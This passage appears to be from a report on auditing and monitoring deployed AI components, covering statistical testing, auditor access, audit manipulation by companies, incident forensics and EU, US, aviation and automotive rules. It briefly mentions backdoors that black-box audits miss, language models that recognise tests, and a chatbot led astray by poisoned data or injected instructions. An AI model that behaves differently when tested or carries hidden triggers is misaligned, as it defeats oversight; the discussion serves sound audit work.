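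A test can use a different mix of cases from the hospital's if the supplier knows the hospital's mix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes estimating how often each operating condition occurs and reweighting the test results to match, much as importance weighting does. Reweighting can't produce a result for a condition with no test cases.

Testers can also estimate how often further cases will reveal new kinds of failure. If 1,000 tests reveal 60 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 6% of further cases will show a kind not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a betting test. The developer can stop testing as soon as an upper limit on the share of cases with new kinds of failure is low enough.

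Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified the failures and software had sorted them into 538 kinds. Even the modest assurance that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify. When a cheap, fallible labeller handled most sessions, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. Li and colleagues also stress that the method ignores how serious a failure is. It can correct for a mix of tasks in testing that differs from the mix in use, but only if the developer knows how they differ and every kind of task has some chance of selection, so it would also fail in the case of the missing pacemakers.

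### What an auditor can find out

An auditor checks a claim against evidence and ideally doesn't work for the company that made the claim. The auditor's access limits what they can establish. Besides black-box, grey-box and white-box access, an auditor may have documentary access, which covers records such as training data, design decisions and the developer's own test results.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays out of reach |
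|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Error rates on chosen inputs, and differences between groups | Which component failed, and failures that no test input triggers |
| Grey-box | Where in the system an error began, and which versions and settings were in use | Why a model supplied by another company gave that answer |
| White-box | Weaknesses found by searching the model's inner workings, and whether its weights have changed | What the developers knew and intended |
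| Documentary | What the developers tested, what they found and who approved the release | How the finished model behaves |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model reveals too little for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a fault that only a particular trigger sets off. They also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

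An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a mistake, and can train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back. Internal signals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Queries can only produce examples of it doing so or not. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike.

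Documents can reveal causes that neither querying a model nor inspecting its weights would show. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's ranking software counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like". The company's analysts found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. But good records are often missing. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report that developers tend to regard documentation as slow and optional.

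Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data or design can produce models that behave differently, so only a test of the finished model provides direct evidence about it. Queries expose fewer trade secrets and less private data than other forms of access, and reduce the risk that someone steals the model. The same test works on any design, so an auditor can compare suppliers and repeat the test after an update. An auditor can also gain some independence by posing as an ordinary user, which requires no cooperation from the company. The bounds on failure rates require only inputs, outputs and correct answers.

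The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can use queries alone to check how often the lung detector fails on hospital B's images, provided the auditor chooses the images and tests the version in use. Showing that the detector has no hidden trigger, or that the supplier should have known about a fault, takes more than queries.

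A black-box test may not reflect how a system behaves in practice, because some language models show signs of recognising tests and a company can change its model after the test. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say that such a test is guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice.

Developers can give auditors deeper access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest either software that lets auditors run their own analyses on the developer's computers, or secure rooms at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules that carry penalties.

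### Passing the audit and then changing the model

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants from one ethnic group. An auditor requests the lender's model's decisions on a random 1,000 of them, and the model approves 500. The auditor estimates an approval rate of 50%, which may be quite accurate. The lender then installs a new model that gives the same answers for those 1,000 people and arbitrary answers for the rest. The true approval rate could now be anywhere from 25% to 75% without contradicting the audit records.

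Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, set out what it would take to prevent this. Let H be the set of models that the company could use, h* the model under audit, and S the cases that the auditor checks. Let μ be the property of interest, for instance the difference in approval rates between two groups, and μ̂ the auditor's estimate. The audit is manipulation-proof within a margin ε if

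|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every h in H that agrees with h* on all of S

The estimate stays accurate when the company switches models, as long as the new model gives the same answers on the audited cases.

This works when the auditor knows that the company's options are limited. Suppose the lender's model must approve everyone above some income and refuse everyone below it. By repeatedly halving the range, the auditor might find that the model refuses an applicant earning $30,000 and approves one earning $30,100. Any other model of this type that gives the same two answers must have its cutoff between those incomes, so its approval rate can hardly differ. Yan and Zhang describe a procedure that needs the fewest queries in the worst case, but it takes too much computation to use. They also offer a faster, randomised version.

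Modern networks are much more flexible. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proves that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries does better than random sampling. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. If B is the number of people the auditor checks, N the number whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap between two groups, and s the size of the larger group, the company can widen the gap by at least

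(N − B) / s

Suppose a company has approved half the people in each of two groups of 1,000. It could approve the 500 it had refused in one group and refuse the 500 it had approved in the other, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor checks the best possible 200 people, the company can open a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

That is the worst case, in which a company wants to discriminate and can build any model. In experiments on three standard datasets with ordinary classifiers, Verma and colleagues found smaller changes than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but never removed it.

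Cheating is even easier if the company chooses which cases the auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can assemble a sample that looks representative and passes a fairness test even though its full data would fail. The paper recommends that auditors draw the sample themselves, or at least have the right to ask for more data, and concludes that a larger sample is the most effective protection.

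Better questions are therefore unlikely to solve the problem for large networks. A more promising approach is to check whether the model has changed. An auditor with white-box access can record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file of weights, and can do the same for the thresholds and instructions. An auditor with only black-box access can return unannounced with new random cases. The company must not be able to tell these cases apart from ordinary ones. The old claim no longer applies after an update, even an honest one. The 30,000 clean tests were run on version 2.1, so version 2.2 must be tested separately.

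### People, records and what happens after a failure

A failed test changes nothing unless someone has to respond to it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) start with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after release. Outside assessors then interview those people, score their work against a list of good practices and write a report with recommendations. Kim and colleagues call this assurance to distinguish it from an audit, which in their usage looks mainly at results and usually happens after release.

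The researchers who designed the method tried it on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They report that it found problems specific to each system, but they ran both trials themselves and did not test whether better scores lead to fewer failures. An assurance report can show that somebody was responsible for testing the lung detector, but the detector still has to be tested.

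Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 papers to work out what a robustness audit should cover. They drew up 43 requirements and had 128 practitioners rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components and services from outside suppliers. This shows that practitioners find the list sensible, but nobody has yet tried it in a real audit, so it is unknown whether an audit based on it would catch a bad component.

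If a component passes its tests but still causes harm, investigators have to work out what happened from the surviving evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the hypothetical example of a financial adviser's chatbot that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a false document in its database, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, an update or a weak check on transactions. The firm that runs the chatbot and the model's developer each hold only part of the evidence needed to identify the cause. A regulator with only black-box access may have to build an imitation of the model and experiment on that, and its conclusions will be less certain than the firm's or the developer's.

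Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. The exact text in front of the model when it gave its answer may vanish within moments, while the model's weights may last for years. A hosted model can also change before an outside investigator gets to it, and they note that outsiders have no standard way to confirm which version they are testing. They have not tried their proposed framework on a real incident. A hospital that depends on a hosted model could use its contract to require the supplier to announce updates, keep old versions and release the relevant logs after an accident.

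## What do laws and standards require?

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get the terms it wants. Laws can impose duties on every supplier, and standards describe ways to fulfil them.

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and migration, or AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. In the EU, the X-ray classifier from the earlier examples would almost certainly belong to the second group. The Act calls the company that develops or sells a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

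### What the AI Act asks of providers

Article 9 requires a provider to manage a system's risks throughout its life. Before release, the provider has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined before the test. The provider sets these thresholds itself, whereas Levy and Perl want a public authority to set them.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act states the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks and supporting monitoring, but lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Other providers must decide for themselves whether to log what each component passed to the next.

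Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, maintained consistently throughout the system's life (official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). It doesn't set a number or a method of measurement, but the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks. Providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. A hospital can then compare the declared figure with its own results, as the four US health systems did with Epic's figures for its second sepsis model.

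Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means continuing to check a product after its release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to tell whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider also has to include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Where relevant, the analysis has to cover how the system interacts with other AI systems, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* page extends this to other devices and software. The provider of the X-ray classifier would therefore have good reason to look at changes in scanner software too.

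Deployers must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions, and tell the provider about problems. But the Act doesn't require a hospital to send the provider confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of patients. Without those diagnoses, the provider may not be able to measure the error rate, however carefully it analyses the data it has.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has to report as soon as it finds that its system probably played a part. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the latest dates, counted from when the provider or deployer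 becomes aware of the incident:

- **2 days** for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for other serious incidents.

The first report can be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This protects the evidence that investigators need to reproduce a failure, but it could delay an urgent repair while the provider notifies the authorities.

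The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, according to law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes two aims for these reports: to warn authorities early about harmful patterns, and to make providers take responsibility for their systems. The definition of a serious incident limits the first aim. If a classifier starts to miss more cases of pneumonia but radiologists catch them all, no patient suffers serious harm and the provider doesn't have to report the decline. The reporting deadline also doesn't start to run until someone notices the failure.

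Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device law already requires them to report harm to patients. A fault in the X-ray classifier that injured patients and also discriminated against some of them could therefore lead to reports under both laws.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the reports for some systems built on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the Office sole charge of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and an explanation of it, order a company to keep its data, and fine companies. It must publish its decisions and name the companies. These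 powers make the Office a forum in Bovens's full sense.

### Suppliers of components

The provider of the whole high-risk system is responsible for monitoring and reporting. A company that supplies only the lung detector might not have these duties, depending on whether the detector itself counts as a high-risk system. The provider of the whole system must still show that it complies, which may require information that only the detector's supplier has.

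The amended wording of Article 25 on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The agreement must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, a related rule requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and to give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The Omnibus also made breaches of either rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

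These rules could give a hospital's main supplier the grey-box access it needs to find a faulty component. They don't give the hospital the same access, so it still has to rely on its own contract or on an authority.

### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for sensitive uses, including Articles 9, 12 and 15 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
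| The same requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |

The original Act also required the Commission to adopt a binding template. The European Parliament and Council replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisations.

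It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but they are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a database of technology laws, therefore treats them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

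They probably have little practical effect yet. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers must check their systems against under Article 72. It amended Article 111 too, so the Act will apply to a high-risk system sold before the new dates only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sells a classifier in December 2026 is therefore unlikely to be required to have a monitoring plan under the AI Act, although medical device law has its own monitoring duties.

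The exemption covers a type of system, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This rule suits learned components poorly because many of their failures begin with a change in the data, not the design. Neither Hospital B's grainy scanner nor a new disease changes the classifier. An old classifier could therefore stay exempt while it became less accurate, then lose its exemption when the provider redesigned it to fix the problem.

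The high-risk duties were delayed mainly because the supporting standards were late. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a system that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission proposed starting the duties only once the standards and other tools were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will begin in December 2027 even if providers still have no standard to follow.

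Other preparations are late too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written just after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, reports that the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports, which was due in August 2025. Several countries had not appointed all the authorities that will receive those reports.

### Medical devices in the United States

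The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before changing an approved device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. A component that needs regular retraining could therefore require many applications.

A predetermined change control plan avoids that. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of the X-ray classifier might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided each new version passes a specified test on images kept out of training. Adding collapsed lungs as a new diagnosis would probably need a separate application.

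The plan is a good way to set tests and pass marks in advance. But it covers changes the manufacturer makes to the device, and doesn't by itself ensure that anyone notices when patients or scanners change.

The FDA learns about failures mainly through incident reports. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. As in the EU, somebody first has to recognise that the device was at fault. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance in health care. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The survey is small, but if over a third of such people can't tell whether they have seen an error, incident reports are likely to miss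 many failures.

The FDA has started to look for better evidence of how AI devices perform in real use. In 2025 it asked the public how to measure this, and ECRI's *AI Resources* lists ECRI's reply. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, December 2026) reported that the FDA had hired ECRI to build a national system for monitoring AI used in patient care. A group of hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data, and the results will go into public dashboards and independent reports. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are on the market, and the FDA has had no central way to follow their performance.

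Public results would help hospitals that have never tested their own models and give the FDA evidence that doesn't depend on the manufacturer. But recruitment of hospitals continues until March 2027, so the dashboards won't be available soon. Results from the participating hospitals may also be a poor guide to other hospitals, as the different sepsis thresholds at Michigan and Emory showed. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure rather than as immediate enforcement.

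### Aircraft and road vehicles

EU lawmakers left aircraft and cars mostly outside the AI Act because both already have detailed safety laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly, and these don't include Articles 72 and 73. When the Commission writes new aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, logging and accuracy. The Omnibus treats industrial machinery similarly, but it also requires the Commission to write machinery rules that reflect Articles 72 and 73 and apply by August 2028.

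In 2024, EASA published guidance on machine learning in aviation. Under this guidance, developers should build in checks that inputs stay within the operational design domain in both range and distribution. A picture from an allowed altitude would pass the range check, but a series of pictures from only the highest allowed altitudes could fail the distribution check. The guidance also calls for monitoring outputs and confidence and recording the results. Engineers should then use operational data to test whether the assumptions in their safety assessment still hold. These provisions are more specific than the AI Act and apply to both the learned component and the system around it. They are guidance, however, and EASA began consulting on more formal specifications in late 2025.

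UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It was the first binding international rule on this kind of automated driving. The car has to detect when it is about to leave the conditions in which the system can operate, and signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop as safely as it can. A recorder logs when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over. The manufacturer has to monitor how its cars perform on the road and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the cars, which can withdraw its approval.

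Regulation No. 157 requires tests of the driving system as a whole, but no separate error rate for a component such as the pedestrian detector. The UN's vehicle forum has since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, which also relies on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in use. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind Regulation No. 157, so Waymo's cars come under US law, which requires manufacturers to report safety defects and recall the affected vehicles.

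ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies to the AI inside the vehicle. It explains how to derive a learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, choose suitable data, and build an argument that the component is safe. It also covers monitoring after release to check whether that argument still holds. It adds to two older standards, one for hazards caused by faults and the other for hazards that arise when everything works as designed, as most of the software did in the Tempe crash. Following it is voluntary, and manufacturers set the limits and intervals for each component themselves.

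### A continuous audit

The European standards body ETSI has tried to turn general duties into a routine that software can mostly carry out. Its specification TS 104 008 describes "continuous auditing based conformity assessment". Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how it works:

1. The provider collects every requirement that applies to the system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
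2. It turns each one into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can read.
3. A trigger starts an assessment. It can be a date, a model update, drift in the data or an unusual result.
4. Software gathers evidence, such as logs, test results, model settings and samples of data, and compares it with the thresholds.
5. The system gets an updated conformity status, with links to the evidence.
6. If the provider makes a correction, the next assessment measures whether it worked.

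The provider can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access. Each system has named owners who decide how to deal with its risks and what to spend on them, and their names stay on record beside the status. A certification body can also use the results, so that a certificate reflects how the system works now rather than at the last review.

For the lung detector, the requirement might be "accuracy", the risk might be a crop that cuts off part of a lung, and the threshold might be 1 failure in 10,000 images. Either an update to the detector or an alarm from one of the tests for changed data would trigger an assessment.

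The example also shows that a single hospital may be unable to confirm the claim. Suppose the supplier installs version 2.2 and hospital B checks all 1,000 of the next month's images without finding a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which is 30 times the limit. The hospital would need two and a half years to confirm the claim, so it could never do so if the supplier updated the detector every six months. Thirty similar hospitals could do it in a month by pooling their images, but somebody would have to organise that and pay radiologists to check the crops.

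The cycle can therefore report a new status every day, but it can't produce evidence any faster than correct answers arrive. A status limited to "conforms" and "does not conform" would hide this, so the provider should also show how many labelled cases support the result and add a third status for claims it has not yet confirmed.

Automation creates a second risk because software can collect some kinds of evidence much more easily than others. It can measure brightness or confidence for every image at almost no cost, while each radiologist's label takes time and money. If most of the metrics are indirect, the system will keep its status when the correct answers change, just as Solozobov's proxies missed every change that affected only the answers.

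### Duties without settled methods

The table compares who has to do what. Compliance is voluntary for the last two rows, and EASA's guidance describes a way to get approval and is not itself a law.

| Rules | Who monitors | Level | How often | Who sees the results | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider, with help from deployers | Whole system and its interactions | No set interval | Authorities, on request or after an incident | Investigation, correction, possible recall |
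| FDA rules | Manufacturer | Device | No general interval | FDA, after an incident | Correction or recall |
| EASA guidance | Developer and operator | Component and system | During operation | Crew and safety engineers | Warning to crew, new safety assessment |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car and its manufacturer | Driving system | During operation | Approval authority, after a critical incident | Handover or stop; possible loss of approval |
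| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manufacturer | Component within vehicle | Manufacturer decides | Reviewers of the safety argument | Revised argument or component |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Provider | AI system | On a schedule and after triggers | Provider or outside auditor | Correction and new measurement |

None of the legal rules in the table sets a maximum error rate for a learned component or says how many labelled cases a provider must check. One reason may be that experts don't yet agree on how to monitor AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied the subject by holding three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and by reviewing 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report the results and sort monitoring into six categories:

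- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
- **Operations:** whether the service stays available and consistent
- **Human factors:** whether people can understand the system and get good results from it
- **Security:** whether it resists attacks and misuse
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and other rules
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

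Most of the monitors in the earlier sections belong to the first category. A provider could satisfy the fifth category while neglecting the first, for example by filing every document on time for a classifier that no longer works.

Rao and colleagues found that everyone involved agrees on the need for monitoring, but that best practices, validated methods and common terms are only beginning to emerge. Their open questions include who should monitor, what to monitor, how often and by which methods. Article 72 assigns monitoring to the provider and leaves most of the other questions to the provider's own plan. The NIST study records opinions and published work, and didn't test any monitoring methods. It also concentrates on generative AI, so it probably understates how much engineers know about monitoring simpler components such as image classifiers.

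Some people see this gap as a reason to impose duties now. Companies have little reason to pay for better methods if nobody asks for evidence, and a legal deadline gives them one. Article 15 follows this approach by requiring accuracy without waiting for benchmarks, which it also encourages. Rao and colleagues observe that the market for monitoring tools is growing quickly to meet demand, which supports the general idea, although they don't say how much of the demand comes from law. Duties can also produce evidence before the methods are perfect. For example, US recall law required Waymo to file the report that gives the dates and causes of its school bus failures.

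The opposite worry is that a company with no agreed way to measure safety will produce documents instead. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness. The compliance guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows how easily such requirements can become a checklist. Its yes-or-no checks include whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes to both even if the results were bad, so these checks can identify providers that have done no testing but can't distinguish a good component from a poor one.

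Paperwork also costs money that a company could spend on testing. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank paper on the FDA, Coleman (2025) warns that regulators might miss devices whose problems appear only after approval, or might raise costs where variation in a device's output harms nobody. Coleman proposes targeting surveillance to avoid both errors.

The case for waiting is weakest where the correct answers eventually become known. Engineers already know how to estimate an X-ray classifier's error rate from a random sample of labelled images, and a regulator could require that today. The case for waiting is stronger for a language model that writes letters to patients, because people may disagree about which letters contain an error, and a second model used to judge the letters may make the same mistakes as the first.

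How much Article 72 demands in practice depends on what authorities accept as a monitoring plan. A provider might promise to "review performance regularly", or it might promise that a radiologist will label 100 randomly chosen images a month at each hospital, state the error rate that will trigger an investigation, and name the person who can withdraw the classifier. Article 72 requires active and systematic monitoring, which favours the second plan but doesn't clearly rule out the first. The Commission could request the second plan's level of detail in its template, though providers will be free not to use the template.
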